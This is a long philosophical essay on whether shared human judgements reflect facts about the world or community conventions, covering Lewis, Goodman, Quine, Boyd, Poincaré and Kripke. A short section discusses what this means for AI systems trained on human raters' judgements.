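# Whether Regularities in Human Judgements Reflect the World or Community Conventions

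## What does it mean for a shared judgement to reflect the world or a convention?

People who live together agree on many judgements, mostly without noticing. Nearly everyone in a British town would accept that the death cap mushroom is poisonous, that a ripe tomato is red, that a certain four-letter word is rude, and that one drives on the left. Each is a judgement regularity, meaning a stable pattern in how people classify, rate or evaluate things. A survey would find about the same level of agreement on all four, but the agreement has different sources, and philosophers have argued since antiquity about what those sources are and how to tell them apart.

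Realism about a kind of judgement is the view that facts that hold whatever the community thinks make such judgements correct or incorrect. Conventionalism is the view that community practice settles, wholly or partly, what makes them correct. Few people hold either view about every kind of judgement. Someone can be a realist about what is poisonous and a conventionalist about traffic rules, and most of the argument concerns the cases in between, such as colour and morality.

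### Where the agreement comes from

People agree that death caps are poisonous because the mushrooms kill people and word spreads, so the source of the agreement is an external fact. Death caps contain amatoxins, which pass from the gut into liver cells and stop them making protein properly, so the cells die. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, 2026) gives a death rate of 10 to 20 percent even with medical care, and notes that cooking does not destroy the toxin.

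Driving is the opposite case. The left side of the road has no special merit, and British drivers keep to it because other British drivers do. This makes driving on the left a convention, which is a regularity that people follow because others do, when another would have worked about as well. The rude word seems similar, because a visitor who knows no English hears only a short, harmless noise.

The tomato is harder to place. Its skin reflects some wavelengths of light more than others, and that is a fact about the tomato. But it looks red because human eyes and brains respond to that light in a particular way, and most people have much the same eyes and brains. This is shared physiology: the sense organs, brain structure and inborn dispositions that people have in common. (Whether communities also choose where red stops and orange starts is a separate dispute.)

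Judgements don't always divide neatly into nature and convention, though people have long sorted them that way. Democritus, the Greek atomist born around 460 BCE, wrote that things are "by convention sweet and by convention bitter", and the same for hot, cold and colour, while in reality there are only atoms and void. Atoms have no sweetness, so sweetness counts as convention. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democritus* reports that the classicist David Furley warned against taking "convention" here to mean anything arbitrary. The same arrangement of atoms may regularly go with the same colour.

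Democritus's explanation of why honey sometimes tastes bitter to people who are ill supports Furley. He held that honey contains atoms of several shapes, and that illness can alter the passages of the sense organs so that they admit a type that makes up only a small part of the honey. On this account, the taste changes because the patient's body has changed, while the honey and the community's habits have stayed the same.

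Physiology is not a matter of convention, because no community could have set it differently. A community could not make honey taste bitter by agreeing that it should. In describing conventionalism, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) treats a choice between conventions as one that universal features of human physiology, perception and cognition leave open. Physiology is also distinct from external facts about tomatoes and honey, since a species with different eyes could look at the same tomato and unanimously agree that it was a different colour.

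If every human society shares a judgement, that is decent but not perfect evidence against convention, since conventions can spread, as the seven-day week has to most of the world. But we cannot tell from this agreement whether the judgement reflects external facts or human physiology, because either could produce it.

### Lewis's account of convention

The standard account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). It addresses an old puzzle about how conventions could begin as agreements, when the first speakers could hardly have agreed on a language without already having one. Lewis explains conventions without any agreement, in terms of coordination problems. These are situations where people's interests mostly coincide, each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, and there is more than one way for everyone to coordinate successfully.

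Suppose two drivers, Asha and Tom, meet on a narrow road every morning. In each cell below, Asha's payoff comes first and Tom's second.

| | Tom keeps left | Tom keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Asha keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Asha keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both drivers keep left, they pass safely. Neither could do better by switching alone, since that would lower the payoff from 1 to 0. Game theorists call such a combination of choices an equilibrium. Both keeping right is also an equilibrium, so the payoffs don't determine which one the drivers will reach.

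Which side each person keeps to depends on what they expect the other to do. Suppose Asha thinks there is a probability *p* that Tom will keep left. Her expected payoff is then *p* from keeping left and 1 − *p* from keeping right, so left is better whenever *p* is above one half. Tom can reason the same way about Asha. If they passed on the left yesterday, each has a reason to expect the other to keep left today, and to expect that the other expects the same. Each safe pass strengthens these expectations, which lead them to keep left again.

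Lewis first defines a convention as a regularity in how a population behaves in some recurring situation, where everyone conforms, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem. His refined definition makes explicit that there must be an alternative regularity that people would prefer to follow if the others followed it. It also requires all of this to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

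A rule can be a convention even if the alternative is worse. Suppose the police fine anyone who keeps right, and the fine lowers that driver's payoff by 0.2. When both drivers keep right, each now gets 0.8 instead of 1. This is still an equilibrium, because a driver who meets right-hand traffic gets 0.8 by joining it and 0 by keeping left. Lewis makes this point about the American highway patrol. The punishments are real, but nobody would drive into oncoming traffic to avoid one, so police enforcement does not make the rule less conventional.

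Critics have attacked nearly every clause of Lewis's definition. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. They know of no alternative, so on Lewis's definition they have no convention, yet it seems plain that they do. Burge seems right that people can follow a convention while sincerely believing it is part of how the world is, so asking them is a poor way to find out whether a shared judgement reflects the world or a convention.

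The rude word also fits Lewis's account less neatly than driving does. It fits insofar as speakers and hearers share an interest in the word having one known force, and another sound would have carried that force just as well. But swearing at a funeral brings reproach as well as confusion, and Margaret Gilbert, among others, objects that Lewis leaves out the "ought" behind this reproach. Lewis replied that conventions tend to become norms because people come to see that others expect and want them to conform. That seems a fair account of how the reproach starts, though Gilbert answers that a tendency is not enough if the "ought" is part of what a convention is.

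### Two tests

Two thought experiments help to distinguish judgements that reflect the world from those that reflect a convention. In the *world test*, we imagine that the world changes while the community's habits, training and expectations stay the same. In the *community test*, we imagine the reverse. Each time, we ask whether the *correct* answer changes, which is different from asking whether people's answers would change. A grim recent example from California shows the difference.

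Between November 2025 and March 2026, doctors in northern California reported 39 cases of suspected amatoxin poisoning in people who had eaten wild mushrooms. Three needed liver transplants and four died. Brandecker and colleagues found that many of the patients had foraged similar-looking mushrooms in other countries. One of those who died, a 49-year-old man, had eaten mushrooms that looked like ones he knew from Mexico. This is close to a real-life world test, because the foragers judged mushrooms as they had learned to elsewhere, and a judgement that had been true there was false in California. The outbreak shows that whether the judgement was correct depended on the mushrooms, not on the foragers' habit. It does not show how often such judgements fail in a new place, because nobody counted the foragers who judged correctly.

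Now run the community test. If everyone in California came to believe that death caps were safe, livers would go on failing.

Sweden provided a real case of the community test in 1967, when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The roads and the drivers' bodies stayed the same, but "one drives on the left" went from true to false. The world test produces much less change. If the steering wheel in every British car were moved to the other side and everyone's expectations stayed the same, people would complain but still keep left. Similarly, the rude word would stop being rude if the community stopped minding it, but no change in the weather or in chemistry would have that effect.

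The judgement that tomatoes are red passes the world test, since a tomato whose skin reflected mostly green light would not be red. The community test has to hold the meanings of words fixed. If English speakers swapped "red" and "green", the sentence "tomatoes are red" would become false, but a change in word meanings could do the same to any true sentence, including one about poison or geology. This shows only that people could have used different words to state the same facts. With the current meaning of "red" held fixed, tomatoes would still be red after the swap.

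Bodies are hard to classify because they belong to both the community and the world. The best approach is to hold them fixed in both tests and vary them separately in a third.

| Does the correct answer change? | Change the world | Change the community's habits | Change the judges' eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mushroom is poisonous | Yes | No | No |
| The tomato is red | Yes | No | Disputed |
| The word is rude | No | Yes | No |
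| One drives on the left | No | Yes | No |

Poison depends on bodies too, but in a different way. Death caps damage the liver, so they would still kill foragers who had different eyes. People judge a tomato's colour with their eyes, so tomatoes might stop looking red if everyone's eyes were different. Whether they would also stop *being* red depends on whether redness is a response-dependent property, one that consists in how suitable judges would respond to a thing.

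### Facts that conventions create

A judgement can be right or wrong even where convention decides the matter. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, gives the example of a twenty-dollar bill. The paper is money because of people's attitudes and a long legal story about the US Treasury, not because of its physics and chemistry. Still, it is a fact that the paper is a twenty-dollar bill, and anyone who believes otherwise is "simply mistaken".

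Searle separates two senses of "objective". Mountains are objective in how they exist, because they would be there whatever anyone felt or thought, but money is not. Claims about money, prices and marriages can still be objective in another sense, because people can establish whether they are true without appealing to anyone's taste. A shopper who thinks the milk costs £1 when the shop charges £1.40 is wrong. So is someone who has believed for thirty years that two friends are married, if the couple never had a legal ceremony.

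A whole community can be mistaken about a mushroom, so its agreement is only evidence, and possibly bad evidence, of what the mushroom is like. It is much harder to see how a whole community could be mistaken in thinking that its banknotes are money, because, as Searle argues, their agreement is part of what makes the banknotes money. They could still all be wrong about a particular note if it were a good forgery.

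### Where a judgement comes from and what makes it correct

Most people who know that death caps are poisonous have never tested one. They heard it from a parent or read it in a guidebook. Their judgement has a social origin, but whether it is correct depends on what the mushroom's toxins do to the liver.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008) distinguishes two kinds of construction. People *causally* construct a thing when they bring it about or keep it going. They *constitutively* construct it when their thinking or practice is part of what makes it that kind of thing. Watches exist because people had the idea of a watch, but an object with the same inner workings could, just possibly, have existed without people. A gathering is a cocktail party only if there are people who take themselves to be at one. The community causes the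 belief that death caps are deadly, but it plays no part in making them deadly. In the case of the rude word, the community both causes the belief that the word is rude and is part of what makes it rude.

An inborn reaction can also depend on a convention. A driver who sees a car in the wrong lane reacts with inborn reflexes, but the lane is wrong only because of a convention.

In arguments about morality, people often confuse how someone learned a view with what makes it correct. Showing that someone learned a moral view from parents and neighbours does not show that convention makes it correct, just as learning multiplication at school does not make arithmetic a school custom. The origin of a shared view does affect how strongly agreement supports it, because the agreement of a thousand people who copied one guidebook is closer in weight to one person's report than to a thousand independent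 ones.

### Why it matters for AI systems that learn from raters

The question matters in practice because developers now rely partly on human judgements to build AI systems. They first train a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to predict the next words in a vast amount of human writing, so it is prone to reproduce whatever that writing contains, including abuse. To correct this, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps.

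Raters, who are people paid to label or compare a system's outputs, rank several answers by some standard such as harmfulness. Where several raters have judged the same answers, the developers combine the verdicts, perhaps by majority. They use the results to train a reward model, a second program that predicts how favourably raters would judge any new answer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Some related methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' choices.

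Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a mushroom is safe to eat, and the raters all learned to forage in a country where mushrooms that look like it are edible. They prefer the reassuring answer, the reward model learns to score reassurance highly, and the chatbot becomes more likely to reassure, though none of these steps involves examining the mushroom. Adding more raters with the same upbringing would make the result look more reliable without making it more accurate. Whether a word is rude, however, is almost the same question as whether the raters agree that it is, provided they belong to the community whose standards are at issue.

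Coyne makes the same distinction between ratings as evidence about a factual matter and ratings as evidence about what a community believes or prefers. For a factual matter, developers need raters who know the subject, and a majority verdict may be defensible. For community standards, they can use a representative pool with no special expertise, and they should keep the proportions. If 60 percent of such a pool finds a word offensive and 40 percent does not, a developer who records only "offensive" omits the disagreement, which is part of the finding.

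## Why would human categories fit the world?

A forager who calls a mushroom a death cap is predicting what it would do to someone who ate it. Nobody has eaten this mushroom, but other death caps have destroyed people's livers, so the forager expects this one to do the same. The prediction works because death caps are alike in ways that affect anyone who eats them. Many other groupings, such as mushrooms that grow within a mile of a church, would not support such a prediction.

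Philosophers call a grouping a natural kind if it supports successful predictions because of how the world is structured. Realists about categories argue that people's categories predict too well to be arbitrary, so they must at least roughly match divisions that exist independently of us. That would also explain why people agree, since they have all been sorting the same world. But past success is a weak guide to which groupings are right.

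### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with the invented word *grue*. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then.

Every emerald examined so far has been green. Every one has also been grue, because someone examined it before 2050 and it was green. So the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two claims part ways over an emerald that a miner first digs up in 2051, which will be green on the first claim and blue on the second. (No emerald changes colour in this story. One that a jeweller examines today stays green after 2050, and stays grue as well.)

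Finding more emeralds before 2050 doesn't help. If E is the evidence that all the emeralds examined so far were green, probability theory gives:

P(all green | E) / P(all grue | E) = [P(E | all green) / P(E | all grue)] × [P(all green) / P(all grue)]

Both claims imply that any emerald examined before 2050 will be green, so the ratio in the first square brackets is 1, and seeing a million green emeralds before then does not change the odds. Nearly everyone is still far more confident in "green", so that confidence must come from something other than the emeralds.

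Goodman had an answer to the obvious complaint that "grue" is rigged because its definition mentions a date. A thing is *bleen* if it is blue and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is green and nobody examines it before then. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to mention a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before 2050, and bleen otherwise", but would need no date for "grue".

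Goodman's own solution appeals to past usage. People have relied on "green" in many predictions, so it is *entrenched*, and "grue" is not. This is rather close to conventionalism, since a community with another history might have entrenched other words. Massimi (2014), in *Natural Kinds and Naturalised Kantianism*, complains that accounts of this sort leave prediction on shaky foundations. The complaint seems fair, because the colour of the next emerald doesn't depend on how people talk about emeralds.

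### An inborn sense of similarity

W. V. Quine took up Goodman's problem in "Natural Kinds" (1969). He argued that people are born with a sense of which things are alike. An animal that has learned to respond to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without some inborn standard of similarity, no creature could form a habit, because all things would seem equally similar to it. We expect future emeralds to be green because green emeralds strike us as alike, while grue emeralds from before and after the date do not.

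That explains why people make the prediction, but not why it should come true. Massimi quotes Quine asking why we should have "better than random or coin-tossing chances of coming out right". In a passage that the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, Quine answers that our sense of similarity is presumably a product of natural selection, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature well enough to give us reasonable success. Animals that grouped poisonous berries with edible ones tended to die before breeding.

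However, natural selection could not have favoured green over grue, because all our ancestors lived before 2050. A creature that expected things to be grue would have eaten the same berries as its neighbours and left as many young. Using the theory of evolution to justify reasoning from past to future would also be circular, since the theory rests on the kind of reasoning Goodman questioned. Quine accepted the circle because he wanted to explain from within science why such predictions succeed, and he had no hope of persuading someone who doubted all of them. His approach is probably enough for the dispute between realists and conventionalists, since both sides expect tomorrow's emeralds to be green.

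A more practical limit is that selection fits a species to what its ancestors needed. In *Naturalizing Kinds*, Khalidi quotes Quine's remark that colour is "king in our innate quality space" but "undistinguished in cosmic circles". Colour helped our ancestors find fruit, but it plays little part in physics. Quine thought each science gradually replaces our inborn standard of similarity with its own, so chemists compare substances by their molecules and biologists compare animals by their ancestry or genes. If he was right, people without scientific training should group things in similar ways, whether or not those groups reflect fundamental features of the world, because they inherited much the same standard.

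### Clusters with causes behind them

Quine's account leaves open which features of the world a good category fits. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, approaches this question through a problem in the work of the 17th-century philosopher John Locke. Locke held that nature makes things similar and different, but that only people sort them into kinds. Suppose that every piece of gold tested so far has dissolved in a certain mixture of acids. Locke thought that a substance owes such powers to its tiny, invisible parts. We can therefore expect the next piece to dissolve only if we have reason to think that its parts are similar, and if people drew the boundary of "gold" arbitrarily, we have no such reason. Locke noticed this problem and suggested that people who study nature should define substances by the qualities they constantly find together.

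Boyd develops this into an account of many kinds as *homeostatic property clusters*, which are sets of properties that often occur together, along with the mechanisms that keep them together. Male blackbirds tend to have black feathers, a yellow bill and a particular song, largely because blackbirds breed with one another. A white blackbird is still a blackbird, because no single feature is essential. The boundaries between species can also be blurred, because a new species separates from an old one through intermediate populations. Boyd argues that a definition precise enough to remove this blur would misrepresent how evolution works.

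Together with the lesson of grue, this gives the realist argument its full form:

1. People use categories to predict things they have not yet observed, and many of the predictions succeed.
2. Past observations cannot explain this alone, because endless other groupings fit the same observations and lead to different predictions.
3. The predictions would succeed if the members of a category had their properties through shared causes, and if people had adjusted the category to follow those causes.
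4. No other explanation does as well, so this is probably what has happened.

Boyd holds that successful induction always requires us to accommodate our categories to the causal structure of the world. He adds that philosophers who dislike talk of hidden causes can accept this too, provided they read "causal structure" as meaning only reliable patterns.

Khalidi describes two cases of people adjusting their categories. Linnaeus, the 18th-century founder of modern biological naming, sorted plants by the number of stamens and pistils in their flowers. Botanists could easily agree on the counts, but this agreement was nearly useless because, as John Stuart Mill objected, plants with the same number have little else in common. Botanists gave the system up. Biologists kept the category "vertebrate" but revised it. They introduced it for animals with a spinal column, later came to think that what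 mattered was descent from a common ancestor, and now include some animals that have no spinal column. Khalidi concedes that revision proves nothing by itself, because people can revise a category to suit their prejudices. The test is whether they can predict more with the new version than with the old.

Step 3 is weaker than it looks because, as Massimi points out, the same cluster of properties could have more than one underlying cause. The word "jade", for example, covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike and are both very tough. A carver who expects a piece of jade to take fine detail without cracking will usually be right, whichever mineral it is. That success is good evidence that something in the stone makes it tough, but poor evidence that every piece is tough for the same reason.

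### What counts as a bird

If categories follow the structure of nature, people who have had no contact with zoologists should still sort animals much as zoologists do. In the 1960s Jared Diamond compared zoologists' categories with those of the Fore, a people of the New Guinea highlands. *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification* (Wilson and Kemp, 2024) reports that he found the Fore's narrowest categories of vertebrates matched the zoologists' species almost perfectly. The Fore and the zoologists had not learned their categories from each other, so a shared convention is unlikely to explain the match.

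Wilson and Kemp ran a broader test of their own, using bird names that anthropologists had compiled with native speakers of three unrelated languages. They compared everyday categories, at about the level of the English "duck" or "pigeon", with a standard scientific checklist from 1974. A category counted as an exact match if it covered all the local members of one scientific group and nothing else. The group could be a single species or something larger, such as a family.

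| Language | Region | Bird categories | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anindilyakwa | Groote Eylandt, Australia | 77 | 55 (71%) |
| Tlingit | South-east Alaska | 86 | 76 (88%) |
| Zapotec | Oaxaca, Mexico | 68 | 51 (75%) |

One mismatch is the Anindilyakwa category *yukwurrijija*, which includes the little eagle, the black falcon and two kites, but not the brown falcon.

These matches are evidence against convention, but they don't show whether the matches come from the birds themselves or from how people see them. Wilson and Kemp therefore took every pair of birds in each language and tried to predict whether the two shared a name. They used four measures of how far apart the birds were: their positions in the 1974 checklist, their positions in its 2023 edition, their distance on a modern evolutionary tree, and their difference in 11 bodily traits such as weight, beak length and leg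 length. Taken singly, the tree did worst in all three languages, though it should have done best if names followed ancestry. The 1974 checklist, which rested mainly on what ornithologists could observe, did best, and adding the bodily traits improved the predictions every time. For example, the little eagle and the whistling kite share a name in Anindilyakwa. The checklist alone gave this a 39 percent chance, and the checklist with bodily traits gave it a 66 percent chance.

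Wilson and Kemp conclude that shared perception explains the match better than the structure of the world does. Linnaeus and his successors saw birds the way everyone else does, so they grouped them the same way, and the match has weakened as biologists have turned to genes. This seriously weakens the simplest realist reading of Diamond's result. But the 11 traits are measurements of the birds themselves, and the length of a beak is as much a fact about the world as the bird's ancestry. The study shows that everyday names follow birds' visible bodies more closely than their ancestry. A realist can accept that, since bodies also support predictions.

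People without scientific training also sometimes notice real distinctions before scientists do. The Iban people of Borneo have long distinguished two kinds of marang tree, but Wilson and Kemp note that Western botanists did not do so until a genetic study in 2022.

The best-known case on the other side comes from the Karam, another people of the New Guinea highlands. The Karam word *yakt* covered birds and bats but not the cassowary, a huge flightless bird with feathers like coarse hair. Its looks would be reason enough to set it apart, but in his 1967 paper "Why Is the Cassowary Not a Bird?", the anthropologist Ralph Bulmer argued that its place in Karam life also kept it out of the category. Karam men spoke of cassowaries as their sisters and cousins, and followed special rules when they hunted them.

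The Karam had a separate name for cassowaries, so they picked out the same creature that zoologists do and differed only over the larger group to put it in. Anindilyakwa speakers also use a different larger group. Their language has no word for "bird", and they class birds with bats and most insects as *wurrajija*, or "winged creatures and others". Boyd's account suggests a reason. Interbreeding keeps the features of a species closely linked, while the visible features of birds in general are linked more loosely, which leaves more to custom. That is an explanation after the fact, but it implies that societies should agree more about narrow categories than about broad ones. Wilson and Kemp say that earlier research suggests they do.

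### More than one right way to sort

Predictive success is always relative to a task and a place. The man from Mexico who died in the Californian mushroom outbreak may have had a category that worked perfectly well at home. *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds* (Magnus, 2012) accordingly defines a category as a natural kind *for a domain* if successful science of that domain cannot do without it.

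The philosopher John Dupré goes further and argues that many different classifications of the same things can be equally real, a position he calls promiscuous realism. Botanists long placed onions and garlic in the lily family, near tulips, and could use that grouping to predict the structure of a flower. Cooks are not making a botanical mistake when they group onions and garlic by flavour, apart from tulips, because they use the grouping to predict the taste of a soup.

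Dupré's view lets people's purposes help decide which categories they use, which seems to concede something to conventionalism. Magnus replies with the old metaphor of carving nature at its joints, as a butcher carves a pig. A butcher has only one job, but biologists may divide the same pig into cells, and biochemists may divide it into molecules. On this picture, the world has more joints than any one way of dividing it would follow. People choose which questions to ask about onions, but whether tulip bulbs make a good base for soup doesn't depend on what cooks agree.

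I find the obvious worry about this reply to be the silly purposes.

Massimi illustrates the problem with *Brontosaurus*. The palaeontologist O. C. Marsh gave that name in the late 1870s to a dinosaur that later specialists identified as an *Apatosaurus*, but the name survived in films and on a 1989 American stamp. If film-makers' purposes count alongside zoologists', *Brontosaurus* might qualify as a kind. The realist can answer that *Brontosaurus* would have to support predictions about dinosaurs, and Massimi agrees that it would do so badly. The case has since become more difficult, because in 2015 Emanuel Tschopp and two colleagues argued from a detailed comparison of skeletons that *Brontosaurus* was a separate genus. Palaeontologists have to decide how many skeletal differences make a genus, even though the differences themselves exist whatever anyone thinks.

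Purposes also affect how long an everyday category lasts. Khalidi argues that scientific categories should replace everyday ones where both serve roughly the same purpose. People who practise folk medicine want to know what causes a disease, so they have reason to give up their categories when doctors find better ones. Cooks have no such reason to defer to botanists, because they classify plants for a different purpose. When a whole society shares a category, this may be partly because its members use it for the same purposes.

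### Which categories the argument covers

Boyd accepts that the world constrains how we should define a category only to the extent that we use the category to predict or explain. He expects the definition of "gene" to contain very little convention and the definition of "fish fork" to be almost entirely conventional. The definition of being legally married in New York is partly conventional. The law requires consent, a psychological matter that helps explain how people behave, but it also refers to properly ordained clergy, and who counts as properly ordained is largely arbitrary.

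"Poisonous", like "gene", clearly describes something that exists independently of a community's conventions. Rude words and traffic rules are harder to classify because they depend on convention but also support excellent predictions. Anyone who knows which words are rude in English can predict which ones will cause offence at a funeral. These predictions succeed because the community's own habits form a real causal pattern. Predictive success can therefore show that a category tracks a real pattern without showing that the pattern exists outside the community.

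The philosopher Ian Hacking raised a related objection, which Boyd sets out to answer in his paper. Classifying people can change them, and then the classification helps to create what it describes. Similarly, if enough depositors come to regard a sound bank as unsafe, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Boyd replies that classifications affect the world only through ordinary causes, such as the withdrawals, so the resulting facts are as real as any others. That seems right, but the bank failed because so many depositors believed it was unsafe, so its failure is not evidence that they were right about it beforehand.

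The argument is weakest for categories that people don't use mainly for prediction. A community that classes death caps as edible will soon discover its mistake, because people who eat them will fall ill. But it may be mistaken about which acts are wrong for centuries without any failed prediction that would expose the error, and explaining how evolution shaped moral feelings would not supply one. Moral realists therefore need some other reason to think that shared moral judgements are correct.

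## How much of what people agree on could be convention?

Successful predictions are a reason to think that a category tracks something real. But besides its predictions, people who share a judgement share a way of describing what they find, a logic for reasoning about it, and a sense of which new cases an old word covers. Conventionalists have argued that a community could have set much of this differently. Their best argument concerns geometry, where anyone can check the numbers. Later arguments make much broader claims, but most of them prove less than the geometry argument does.

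### A world where rulers shrink

In Euclid's geometry, the circumference of every circle is π times its diameter. In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), Henri Poincaré imagined a world whose inhabitants would measure a different ratio. His world was a sphere, though later writers often describe it as a disc. In a disc of radius R, the temperature at a distance r from the centre is proportional to R² − r², so it is highest at the centre and falls to absolute zero at the edge. Everything inside, including the inhabitants and their measuring rods, instantly shrinks or expands in proportion to the temperature. An object that is 1 metre long at the centre is therefore 1 − r²/R² metres long at distance r.

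Suppose the disc has a radius R of 100 metres by our measure, and the inhabitants lay small rulers end to end from the centre to a point that we measure as r metres away. Adding up the shrinking steps gives them a distance of (R/2) × ln[(R + r)/(R − r)]. They can also lay rulers around a circle and compare the two results.

| Our distance from the centre | Length of their "metre" there | Radius they measure | Circumference they measure | Circumference ÷ diameter |
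|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.99 m | 10.0 | 63.5 | 3.16 |
| 50 m | 0.75 m | 54.9 | 419 | 3.81 |
| 90 m | 0.19 m | 147 | 2,976 | 10.1 |

Euclidean geometry is almost right near the centre but badly wrong further out. The inhabitants never reach the edge, because their steps shrink as they approach it. Looking along a ruler would not reveal the distortion either, because Poincaré also has light bend into arcs of circles, which are the shortest routes by the inhabitants' own rulers.

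Two physicists in the disc could agree on every reading and still disagree about space. One might hold that rulers keep their length and space is curved, the other that space is flat and heat shrinks the rulers. Poincaré thought that no experiment could decide between these views, and that experiments show us "not what is the truest, but what is the most convenient geometry". He compared the choice to one between metres and feet.

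Poincaré's example depends on heat that affects all materials equally. Ordinary heat expands steel and wood by different amounts, so the inhabitants could detect it by comparing the two.

He also expected physicists to keep Euclid's flat geometry whatever they measured. If measurements of distant stars seemed to contradict it, he thought, everyone would prefer to say that light does not travel in straight lines. He was wrong, because general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, uses curved geometry. In a lecture that Geometry Matters reproduces, Einstein considers measurements on a rotating system. Rulers contract along their direction of motion, so more of them fit around the rim of a spinning disc than Euclid's geometry allows. Einstein said he would not have reached his theory if he had refused to treat measurements with rulers as evidence about geometry.

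Physicists can rewrite much of general relativity as a theory of flat space with a field that distorts rulers and clocks. Few do, because the rewritten theory adds a flat background that no measurement could reveal. That is a good reason to prefer the curved-space version, though Poincaré could fairly call it a reason of convenience.

Whoever is right, the convention covers very little. Both physicists in the disc count 419 metres around the middle circle, and agreeing on 345, the figure Euclidean geometry gives for their radius, would not change their count.

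### Could logic be a convention?

In the 1930s A. J. Ayer and other philosophers known as logical positivists held that the truths of logic and mathematics depend only on how people have decided to use words. That would explain why nobody needs to do an experiment to check them. Quine found a difficulty, which he set out in *Truth by Convention* (1936). It applies to even the simplest piece of reasoning:

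1. This mushroom is a death cap.
2. If this mushroom is a death cap, it is poisonous.
3. So this mushroom is poisonous.

Suppose the third line follows only because of a convention that whenever "p" and "if p then q" are true, "q" is to count as true. The convention is general, so somebody has to apply it to the lines about mushrooms. They must reason that if the first two lines are true, then the third counts as true, that the first two lines are true, and that the third therefore counts as true. But this is another step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", which is what the convention was supposed to justify. Citing the convention again requires a further step of the same kind. In Quine's words, "logic is needed for inferring logic from the conventions". Speaks (2007) explains in *Quine's critique of linguistic theories of the a priori* that a community cannot avoid this problem by stipulating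 each logical truth separately, because there are infinitely many.

One solution Quine considered is that people follow conventions of logic before anyone states them, just as they speak grammatically before anyone writes a grammar. He conceded that this fits what people do. But he doubted that calling such behaviour "conventional" adds anything to the observation that people firmly accept logic, and he worried that the word would become an "idle label".

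Lewis's account of convention was partly an answer to Quine. On this account, a convention doesn't have to begin with an agreement, but it must have a workable alternative, which gives the term "convention" some content. For example, English speakers could easily have had another word for cows.

This saves the idea that language is conventional, but it does much less for the idea that logic is. Lewis himself held only that convention settles which words we use to state a necessary truth, as it does for a truth of geology. It is also hard to say what the alternative to our mushroom reasoning would be. A community that accepted the first two lines and denied the third might mean something else by "if", in which case it would differ from us only in vocabulary. Otherwise it would be making a mistake that probably wouldn't last long.

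Logicians do have rival systems. Intuitionists, for example, do not assume that every mathematical statement is either true or false. Convention might play some part in choosing among these systems, but intuitionists still infer the third line from the first two. Building on *Truth by Convention*, Saul Kripke argued that nobody could *adopt* certain basic principles of logic, because a person who did not already reason by them could not apply them. *Kripke, Quine, the 'adoption problem' and the empirical conception of logic* (2024) defends something close to this claim.

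### Plus and quus

Kripke is better known for *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which draws a far broader argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. The argument casts doubt on whether anyone means anything in particular by a word.

Suppose a girl called Mina has never added a number as large as 57. Her teacher asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because what she has always meant by "plus" is *quus*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the definition:

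x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum Mina has ever done fits both rules. The sceptic accepts that adding 68 to 57 gives 125, but he asks what makes it true that Mina meant addition. His question resembles Goodman's puzzle about grue, except that Goodman's puzzle is about predicting what will happen next.

She might reply that she learned a method, which is to count out 68 marbles, count out 57 more, and then count the whole heap. The sceptic can ask the same question about "count", since she has only ever counted small heaps. Or she might say that she was always disposed to answer 125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes two problems with this reply. Some numbers are too large for any human brain to add, so nobody has a disposition to add them correctly. People are also disposed to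 make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and if dispositions fixed meaning, 28 would be the right answer given what this person means by "+".

*The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian, 1989) illustrates the second problem with a person who, on a dark night, calls a cow that looks like a horse "horse". If "horse" meant whatever the speaker was disposed to call "horse", it would mean "horse or cow", and the speaker would have made no mistake.

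In his solution, Kripke gives up looking for a fact about Mina alone. We can properly say that she means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough, and this practice is useful because it tells us whom to trust with the change. If we consider her in isolation, there is no difference between the right answer and the answer that feels right to her, but other people in a community can correct her.

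Simon Blackburn objects that the community is no better off than Mina. It too has done only finitely many sums, and they all fit some rule like quus that differs from addition at numbers nobody has reached. If seeming right to one person does not make an answer right, it is hard to see why seeming right to a million people would. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, also doubts that Kripke's solution is coherent. One reason for doubt is that the solution, as most readers understand it, treats remarks about meaning as doing something other than stating facts. Such remarks would still need conditions for their correct use, and the sceptic could ask what fixes those conditions.

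A whole community can get arithmetic wrong. In 1873 the amateur mathematician William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places, calculated by hand. Mathematicians accepted his digits for some seventy years, until D. F. Ferguson found in the 1940s that they were wrong from the 528th place onwards. The correct digits were the same throughout that time, so they did not depend on what mathematicians agreed on.

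Kripke denied that the right answer to a sum is, by definition, whatever nearly everyone would say. A defender could add that what counts is the agreement people reach after careful checking, and that Ferguson's digits have that kind of agreement. But checking carefully means following the rule correctly, and agreement was supposed to explain what following it correctly is.

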